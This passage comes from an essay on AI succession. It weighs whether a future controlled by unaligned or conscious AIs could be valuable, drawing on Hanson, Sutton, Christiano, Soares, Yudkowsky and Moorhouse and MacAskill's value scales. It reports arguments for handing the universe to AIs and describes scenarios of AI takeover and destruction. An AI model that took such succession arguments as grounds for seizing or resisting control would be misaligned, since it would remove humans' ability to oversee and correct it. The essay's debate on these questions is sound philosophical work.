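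Accidental experiences could also be bad. The tens of billions of animals that people slaughter each year suffer as a side effect of producing cheap meat. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence might give its worker programs the capacity for pain if that was the most efficient way to direct them, and it might lack the empathy that makes people hesitate. A commenter on Barnett's post doubted that clever minds would need pain, since they could foresee damage without it, but thought fear and stress might be useful. A future with many conscious AIs could therefore be worse than one with none.

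In *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, one participant points out that conscious beings don't reliably do good things, even for other conscious machines, while an AI with good values would look after its own welfare too. Another agrees, but replies that no outcome is guaranteed to be good, and that a future with vast numbers of unaligned but conscious AIs could very plausibly be wonderful. Both may be right, since consciousness makes it possible for a future to go well or badly for those who live in it but doesn't ensure a good outcome.

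Another of Barnett's readers thought that even someone who shared his uncertainty should want people to keep control for now, because people could give AIs the universe later if AIs turned out to deserve it, but couldn't easily take it back. Barnett replied that keeping control helps only if people would choose well, and that waiting isn't neutral, because everyone now alive would die of old age in the meantime and leave the world to strangers anyway.

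### Values that change between generations

That last reply resembles an argument Hanson has made for years. Human values have changed enormously over the centuries, and many of our ancestors would have hated what we believe. Hanson expects our biological descendants to become just as strange to us, with or without AI. He therefore thinks much of the fear of AI is fear of the future, and that people should extend to artificial descendants some of the tolerance they would want for their children. Carlsmith discusses Hanson's charge that people who worry about AI treat AIs as an alien "other" and want too much control over later values. He finds parts of the charge implausible but thinks it points to something that should trouble them.

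Slow change might be as destructive as a takeover. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of the previous one's values and replaces the rest with something unrelated. After a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years, 37% of the original values remain. After a thousand generations, 0.004% remain. If fragility means that a future with so few of our values is worth almost nothing to us, then we should expect the same of the future our own descendants make.

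Human history doesn't fit the model very well, though. People were making flutes out of bird bones about 40,000 years ago, some 1,600 generations back, and their descendants still love music, fall in love, enjoy gossip and get bored. Beliefs about whom people may enslave, which gods they should worship and what women may do have changed the most. Those changes matter a great deal, but they took place among people with much the same brains. An AI doesn't have that brain to keep its values stable, although it does have the writing those brains produced.

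Hanson's argument gets stronger as technology gives people more ways to alter themselves. Parents who could edit their children's genes, or uploads who could edit their own minds, might eventually drop the parts of human nature that have lasted since the flutes were made. The argument for keeping control of AI would then also be a reason to be careful about those changes.

Shah accepted that consequence. When Barnett asked whether he was equally afraid of the next generation of humans, he said it would be terrible if they came to believe war was the only glory and had the power to spread that belief across the universe. He worried less about them than about AIs because he shares much more background with future humans. He also thought future people might soon be able to choose which values to pass on. Barnett noted that utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago, so he doubted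 that anyone should count on ordinary culture to preserve it.

Past tolerance is also a doubtful guide. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano says that our ancestors may have been open to changes in values out of necessity rather than choice. People couldn't stop their grandchildren from disagreeing with them. We are glad they couldn't, but we judge the result by the values we ended up with, so we would be glad whatever those values were. A successful paperclip maker would approve of the change that produced it for the same reason.

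Hanson doesn't welcome every change. In recent years he has warned about what he calls cultural drift, in which a rich and increasingly uniform world changes its norms with nothing to weed out the harmful ones. This warning fits awkwardly with a general tolerance of whatever comes next, though someone could consistently fear bad changes and still think that AIs deserve the same consideration as grandchildren.

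Hanson is most persuasive about how people should treat AIs, but that is a separate question from what the AIs' future would be worth. According to Christiano's summary, Hanson and Sutton hold that people shouldn't try to build a society in which AIs do humans' bidding forever, because we wouldn't accept that if our positions were reversed. Someone could accept this argument and refuse to enslave a paperclip-making AI, yet still think it would be a disaster to let it have the galaxies.

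### Handing over willingly

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes further than asking for tolerance. He argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", and again on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole and people don't agree on how to run the world. He thinks researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that AIs, or people greatly enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed us.

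He encourages people to feel good about this. In his view, the universe has gone from dust to stars to living things that copy themselves, and is now producing things that minds design. He says we can choose to see those designed minds as our offspring and take pride in them, or as outsiders and be horrified.

Even if all four steps are right, they only show who would end up with power. The step about power applies equally to a joyful AI and an unfeeling one, if both are clever enough. Calling an AI our child doesn't help much either. Parents can usually expect a child to laugh, make friends and mind being alone because it has a human body and brain, not because they call it their child. If succession is inevitable, people have all the more reason to care about which AI succeeds them.

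Daniel Faggella, who organised a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. He thinks it would at least have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. He doesn't assume that the present race between companies will produce such an AI, so his position is compatible with most of what Yudkowsky says about the AIs that companies are likely to build.

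An essay from Forethought makes a more cautious case for handing over to AIs that pursue the good. The handover only has to lead to a better future than people would otherwise get, which, according to the essay, is likely to be far from ideal. Human values will shift dramatically over long periods even without a handover. People could also keep the region around the Earth for their present values and let the AIs make distant space as valuable as possible. On many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is also what we would want after ideal reflection, so the result might seem alien to us now but not to our better-informed selves.

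The last point would make the handover fit Yudkowsky's claim about worth quite well, because an AI that pursued what people would want on reflection would have the inheritance he asks for. The essay supports succession by AIs with good values, while Sutton's argument would apply to any AI clever enough.

### Christiano's good successors

In a 2018 post, Christiano asked which AIs people should be happy to hand the universe to, even though those AIs aren't trying to do what people want. He thought this was probably the most important open question in moral philosophy, because hardly anyone had studied it and people might need the answer soon. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a later analysis, describes his subject as whether an unaligned AI could be morally valuable by its own standards and even by ours.

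He disagrees with people who would be happy for any AIs we create. He thinks they imagine AIs as children who will spread through space making their own strange kind of art, and that it would be just as realistic to picture "automated PepsiCo" spreading through space and maximising its own strange kind of profit.

His example of a better successor is deliberately far-fetched. Programmers simulate the Earth and let evolution run, restarting as often as necessary, until it produces an intelligent species with a civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less advanced than ours, they show it the real world and give it control. The simulated people might live a thousand times faster than we do. If they built their own AI, they could supervise it more easily than we could, because its speed advantage over them would be smaller.

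Some of Christiano's readers thought this proved less than it seemed to. If we would trust the simulated people because we expect them to love their friends and enjoy their lives, then their values overlap with ours. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want, so these people wouldn't count as aligned. But Yudkowsky's claim is about which values shape the future, and he could agree that a civilisation with decent values would make a decent future, even if nobody had given it those values on purpose.

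Christiano's second reason for handing over control doesn't depend on how much we like the simulated people's values. It comes from the golden rule. We might have been the ones in the simulation, and then we would want the people outside to let us out rather than take a large risk of extinction for everybody. If civilisations that reason this way all help one another, each gains a chance of control in places where it would otherwise have had none.

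This works only if they help the right civilisations. One that lets anybody out will also let out those who would never return the favour, so handing control to it is little better than handing control to a random species. One reader treated the problem as a chain. Suppose each civilisation in a group of cooperators has a probability a of managing its own AI well, a probability b of passing control to another, and otherwise loses everything. If it always picks a fellow cooperator, the probability P that control ends up in good hands satisfies

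P = a + bP, so P = a / (1 − b).

With a at 10% and b at 80%, P is 50%, five times what each would achieve alone. If a quarter of the handovers went by mistake to civilisations that wasted the opportunity, P would fall to

0.1 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 25%.

Identifying the cooperators could be very hard. Whether a simulated species would reciprocate depends on what it expected of the species in its own simulations, and so on without an obvious end. An exact simulation of a civilisation also has to include the simulations that civilisation runs, so the people running it could test only civilisations that used less computing power than their own. For any others, they would have to predict how an alien society behaves without watching it, which one reader thought might be as difficult as aligning an AI. The aliens might also realise that someone was testing them and pretend to cooperate.

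Christiano was more hopeful. The testers could show the aliens fake results of enormous calculations, because simulating a person who believes he has seen such a result takes hardly more computing power than simulating the person. They could also rerun the same history under many conditions and ask some of the aliens to explain how the others made decisions. He suggested letting each civilisation out with a probability equal to the probability that it would do the same for others.

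All this concerns minds that evolved in a society. People couldn't use it to judge whether a language model would be a good successor, since nobody has any evidence that such a model would return a favour to creatures it had never met. Even if a probably good successor were available, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI, because people could still choose to hand over control later.

If an AI deserved control only because of the golden rule, that also would not change the claim about what its future is worth. The universe it controlled might be dull by our standards, and people would get their reward in other worlds, where another civilisation had let them out.

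### Cosmopolitan values

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares says he would count it as a win if strange artificial or alien minds filled the future and had their own kind of fun, even in ways he couldn't understand. But he argues that people who say "let the AIs have their turn" are relying on a generosity towards unfamiliar minds that humans happen to have and AIs may lack.

If there are other young civilisations within reach, an AI without that generosity would destroy them too. In Soares's story, an AI burns the Earth for fuel, then does the same to aliens and their children around other stars. It uses the energy to fill galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy some drive left over from its training, though it feels nothing and there is no audience. A reader of Christiano's 2018 post concluded that if valuable alien life is probably out there, an AI with no moral value that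 spreads through space is much worse than a nuclear war, which would at least leave the aliens alone.

Christiano accepted the thesis but thought Soares hadn't engaged with what Hanson and Sutton believe. According to Christiano, the two think the paperclip example makes people give up their sympathy for AIs only because it rests on the very unrealistic assumption that what AIs make will be sterile and dull.

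Soares's thesis leaves a gap, because an AI can lack cosmopolitan values and still have a life that a cosmopolitan would value. Many human societies have cared nothing for foreigners, yet their members loved, joked and made beautiful things, and we are glad they lived. A civilisation of AIs that despised all other beings but had a wonderful time together would be a catastrophe for its neighbours, but it would not be worthless. Soares's conclusion also depends on the AI being unable to have fun, a premise he introduces through the empty theatre in his story.

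Whether a real superintelligence would be like that depends on how it was developed. Soares's picture is most plausible for an AI whose training rewarded only results, because an AI can get results without enjoying anything. It is less plausible for an AI that kept much of what it learned from human writing, where people often describe enjoyment as the point of doing things. But an AI might want to carry on the human pursuit of enjoyment without being conscious, and its civilisation would then contain no joy even if it often referred to it.

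### The aliens in "Three Worlds Collide"

In 2009, shortly after the post on fragile value, Yudkowsky published a story called "Three Worlds Collide", in which a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters consider it the heart of morality to eat most of their own children, who are conscious and suffer terribly. The Superhappies have done away with pain and live in almost constant pleasure and affection. They are as horrified that humans let their children suffer as humans are that the Babyeaters eat theirs.

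The Superhappies propose a compromise in which every species changes. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before they become conscious. Humans would give up pain and embarrassment, and both humans and Superhappies would start eating infants that have never been conscious. In one of Yudkowsky's two endings, humanity accepts. In the other, the crew blow up a star to cut most of humanity off from the aliens, killing billions of people who live near it.

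Neither species inherited anything from humans. Yet the crew are desperate to save the Babyeaters' children from suffering. The Superhappies are harder to pity, but they are honest, loving and very happy. If they filled the universe, few readers would call that future almost worthless, even if many would mourn what was missing. On a literal reading of the post, though, a future without detailed inheritance from human morals would be worth almost nothing, even if its inhabitants loved one another deeply.

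The story is a fair test of what Yudkowsky's readers value, and probably of what he values, but it isn't evidence about which minds are likely to exist, because he invented the aliens and made them people that humans could argue with. His natural defence is that both alien species, unlike an AI, evolved in groups and might have acquired honesty and affection for some of the same reasons humans did. This is a good reason to expect less of an AI than of an alien. But in making this defence, he would concede that overlap with human values can make a future good, wherever the overlap comes from.

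"Almost nothing of worth" is therefore too strong. A trillion satisfied AIs could have more good lives than all the humans who have ever lived, and nobody who cares about welfare should call that almost nothing. It might still be a tiny part of what the same galaxies could have held if someone had aimed at good lives, and Yudkowsky's claim is much easier to defend if it means that most of this possible value would be lost. The phrase also leaves out futures worse than an empty universe, such as one shaped by minds like the Babyeaters, which would contain a great deal that mattered, but most of it would be terrible.

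The original wording fits best when nobody is left to experience anything, or when the AI's few conscious creatures are accidents and it neither cares about them nor enjoys being them. If the AI feels, plays and is fond of others of its kind, a better forecast is that its future would probably be much worse than the best one people could have made. How much worse depends on how much of human values it shares.

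## How much of the possible value would be lost

Whether a future is worth almost nothing depends on what one compares it with. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale on which 0 is extinction with no valuable successor and 1 is the best feasible future, which they define as what people would achieve at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. They call a future near-best if it scores above 0.9 and mostly great if it scores above 0.5.

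Gambles define the scores between extinction, at 0, and the best feasible future, at 1. A future scores 0.3 if getting it for certain is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. This only works for moral views that can rank all such gambles consistently. The zero point is also a little vague because, as a reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, pointed out, humanity could die out violently next year or gently after a million pleasant years.

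A future can be delightful for everyone in it and still score close to 0 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best possible future is 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free, with no war and very little suffering, even among animals. Most people would rather have this for certain than take a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction, so they would score it above 0.1, but on some moral views it scores less than a billionth.

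In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse points out that even a future that scored only 0.00001 could contain far more good than people have achieved so far.

### Views that are easy or hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if it rates a wide range of futures as nearly the best, and fussy if it rates only a narrow range that highly. To classify a view, they suppose that people survive but try no harder than today to bring about whatever is best. The view is fussy if the probability of a mostly great future would then be below about 1%.

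Linear views are fussy partly because of the size of the universe. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and nothing else would score one 20 billionth, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures imply about 10²² stars. If each is like the Sun, the sunlight that falls on the Earth is about

4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 10²² ≈ 5 × 10⁻³²

of all the starlight. A thriving Earth in an otherwise wasted universe would therefore score about 5 × 10⁻³², even if its people used their energy as well as anyone could.

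Linear views also require that nearly all resources go to the best use. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this use to be far better than almost any other. In a survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Other kinds of mind might have experiences far better than any human's. If so, even a civilisation that filled every galaxy with happy people might score well below 0.5. A survey of human memories is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could build, though possible minds presumably vary much more than human ones.

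Bounded views can give a very different answer. Suppose the value of a future with P flourishing people is

P / (P + h),

where h is the number of people at which value reaches half its ceiling. If h is 5 billion, a thriving Earth with 10 billion people scores 0.67, which is most of the value that any future could have. If h is 100 billion, it scores 0.09. If h is a billion billion, it scores only about a hundred-millionth. A ceiling therefore makes a view easygoing only if a fairly small population can get close to it.

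In the discussion thread, Moorhouse mentions the view that someone might want only their own part of the universe to go well, as long as nothing morally repugnant happened elsewhere. On that view, the future could be great if an AI left people a thriving Earth and made paperclips everywhere else. He thinks the essays make such views harder to defend than they first seem, but not "totally doomed".

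### Why a ceiling may not help

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are also fussy. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may be infinite, other civilisations have probably already created far more value than humanity could ever add. Humanity's choices would then cover only a very short stretch of the curve, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. If other civilisations already contain a thousand times as many people as humanity could ever add, the formula above is linear to within about 0.1% for anything humanity does.

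Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument covers many bounded views of the whole universe, but not all of them. It doesn't hold if value is 1 − 2^(−P/h). A large population elsewhere then reduces the value of everything humanity might do by the same factor, so a thriving Earth keeps its share of the value that people could add.

The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Oddly, such views can imply that we should reject an option even if it gives the universe at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of goodness. They also need a way to combine good and bad things.

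One method applies the curve to good and bad things separately, then subtracts the bad from the good. Suppose the common-sense utopia scores 0.8 and an equal amount of misery scores −0.8. A civilisation that filled 10²² star systems with happy people, but also contained one system's worth of misery, would score about 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Under this method, a future can achieve most of the possible value with relatively few good things, but only if it contains almost nothing bad.

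The other method subtracts the bad from the good first, and then applies the curve. This gives an easygoing view, but it implies that a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness would cancel out, and that adding a single common-sense utopia would make the whole future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that hard to believe. A reader suggested avoiding this problem by multiplying people's average welfare by a function that levels off as the population grows. Someone replied that the idea came from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, but that it probably makes near-term extinction look very attractive.

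The requirement that a good future contain almost no misery supports Yudkowsky's claim less than the view that value grows linearly with the number of galaxies used well. A universe of paperclips contains no misery, so a contented Earth surrounded by paperclips might still score highly on a view that counts good and bad separately.

### Uncertainty about which view is right

Someone might not know which of these views to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who gives equal credence to three of them.

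| | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The common-sense utopia's average score of 0.53, which seems to favor the easygoing views, assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Around the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the linear view's score for any fixed amount of good to less than a billionth of what it was, while hardly changing the bounded views' scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is absurd for a view on which size matters to lose nearly all its influence because the universe is bigger.

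Suppose a cautious plan has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If the near-best future scores 1 and the dystopia is the worst feasible one, simple averaging gives the cautious plan 0.53 and the ambitious plan about −330.

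A second method rescales each view so that its scores are equally spread out across futures, which puts the cautious plan only slightly ahead. A third scales the views to match where they seem to agree, such as on how bad each extra unit of suffering is, and strongly favours the ambitious plan. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer the last two methods, which give linear views more influence over choices between futures better than extinction. They hold this view tentatively, because there is no settled way to make these comparisons. If they are right, even someone who finds bounded views more plausible might have to treat losing the galaxies as the larger part of what is at stake.

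### Three outcomes ranked

The table below compares two outcomes of a takeover with a future in which people keep control, assuming that the AI's machines feel nothing. The bounded view here sets h at 5 billion and is applied only to the difference humanity makes. A person-affecting view counts only effects on particular people, usually those who already exist or will exist whatever anyone does.

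| | People die and the AI uses everything | People keep the Earth and the AI uses the rest | People stay in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 5 × 10⁻³² | About 0.1 |
| Bounded | 0 | 0.67 | Up to 1 |
| Person-affecting | Terrible | Good | Good, perhaps better |

On the linear view, the first two outcomes are almost equal in value. Saving everyone on Earth would matter no more than raising the chance of human control by one part in 2 × 10³⁰. Few people would act on that. MacAskill says in *Better Futures* (2025) that special obligations to people alive now also count, though he leaves them out of his calculations.

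On the bounded view, sparing people saves most of the value, and human control might even be worse than confinement to the Earth. If good and bad were counted separately, a future in which people filled every galaxy but made 10 billion lives miserable along the way would score 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, half the score of a contented Earth surrounded by paperclips.

On a person-affecting view, what matters most is whether existing people live. Those people might still want the galaxies if they could use them to live for billions of years. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, quoted in the newsletter Future Matters, say that people who find this kind of view more plausible could still be wrong, and so should give possible future lives some value. There could be so many such lives that even a small value for each would add up to a great deal.

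The 0.1 for human control is slightly more optimistic than MacAskill's own estimate. It means a takeover would destroy a tenth of the possible value, because people would have failed to achieve the rest anyway. He illustrates this by assuming an 80% chance of survival, counting loss of control to valueless AIs as not surviving even if nobody dies. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future ideal whenever people survived would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, or 36 times as much.

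One reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's announcement of the essays, objected that nobody who has looked closely at AI should put the chance of disaster below 10%. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who think disaster is very likely. If the future is still worth 0.1 when people survive, failing to survive and failing to flourish become equally large problems when the chance of survival falls to 10%.

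Another criticism is that if the value of the future is a product of many factors, fixing one or two of them might only raise it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible value. A commenter on the summary of *No Easy Eutopia* concluded that there is much more to gain in worlds where people tend to get things right. MacAskill replied that this depends on whether there are five factors or a hundred. If people in control had an even chance of achieving 10⁻¹⁰ or 0.9 of the best possible value, the expected loss from a worthless takeover would be 0.45, and practically all of it would come from the case where people would have done well. Pessimism about people therefore reduces the expected loss from a takeover, even if one is equally pessimistic about the AI.

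A reader in the discussion thread questioned whether the best feasible future is a useful target, since the authors think people will probably fail to reach it. He would rather improve society so that it reliably moves towards better futures, even if it never reaches the best one.

### Whether the score could fall below zero

The simple model multiplies five factors between 0 and 1, so it can't represent a future that is worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, since people could spread suffering wildlife through space, mistreat digital minds or punish wrongdoers excessively. If one factor could instead fall anywhere between −1 and 1, half of all futures would be worse than nothing and the average value would drop from about 0.03 to zero. Moorhouse says he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that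 they don't consider such futures very unlikely.

After a takeover, the AI's worker programs might suffer, if it gave them the capacity for pain that Sotala and Gloor worry about. The AI could create vast numbers of suffering minds by accident if very simple programs can suffer, but fewer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

MacAskill's personal estimate is that bad things such as suffering should count four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. Suppose the AI spends 1% of its resources on workers who suffer. Because it isn't trying to cause suffering, suppose also that these resources produce only a millionth as much of it as they could have produced happiness. With a weight of ten, the linear score is

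−10 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = −10⁻⁷.

This is barely below zero, but its magnitude is about 2 × 10²⁴ times the value of a thriving Earth. On a linear view, whether the AI's workers suffer would matter far more than whether the AI spares humanity. On the bounded view that counts good and bad separately, the suffering would score close to −1, and the score for the outcome in which people keep the Earth would fall from 0.67 to about −0.33.

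Even if an AI's workers were contented, their lives might not make the future better. On critical-level views, a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold, and a life below the threshold subtracts value. An AI might start a program for one task and switch it off a minute later. If the threshold is 10 units of welfare and the program's brief life contains 1, each such life makes the future worse by 9.

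People who care most about preventing suffering might accept a universe of paperclips, and even prefer it to one in which people settle every galaxy and make some of the mistakes above. They would mainly want to know whether anything in the AI's factories could suffer. They could still object strongly to an AI killing everyone on Earth, because that would probably cause a great deal of suffering.

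The view in the earlier table that value has an upper limit but no lower limit leads to a similar result. If the worst future scores −10,000, extinction is better than survival whenever the chance of that future exceeds about one in 10,000, even if survival would otherwise lead to the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill count this result against the view, but some people with suffering-focused values would accept the result.

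### Empty space and aliens

If humans went extinct, another civilisation might eventually take their place. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that if people died out but most other mammals survived, there would be a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, there would be about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of space. The essay suggests that if these successors did as well as people, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears.

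If people would have scored 0.1, a plague that killed everyone would still leave an expected score of 0.075, because of these successors, but an AI that filled the reachable universe with paperclips would leave nothing. A commenter on the announcement cited an estimate that other civilisations would eventually use at least 84% of the resources humanity left behind, which would raise the 0.075 to at least 0.084. The possibility of successors weakens Barnett's point that an AI, unlike an asteroid, would probably leave a civilisation behind. Using the 0.075 figure, a takeover is better than an asteroid only if the AI's civilisation is worth more than three quarters as much as a human one.

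The figures depend on guesses about how common aliens are and how good they would be. If there are none within reach and no other species replaces people, an AI with even slightly worthwhile experiences would be better than an empty universe. If the nearest aliens would spread misery, an AI that felt nothing but kept them out might be better than no AI at all.

Forethought also points out that calling a takeover bad in the long run means judging the AI's civilisation to be worse than a human one. Anyone who judges this can't consistently say that the quality of distant futures is impossible to predict. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that Forethought shows how present choices could have lasting effects, but not that anyone can tell whether those effects would be good. Immortal rulers, for example, might preserve their mistakes for ever or have time to learn from them.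 This doubt is reasonable for immortal rulers. It hardly applies to machines that feel nothing and make paperclips, but it applies much more to a conscious AI that has learned some of its values from people.
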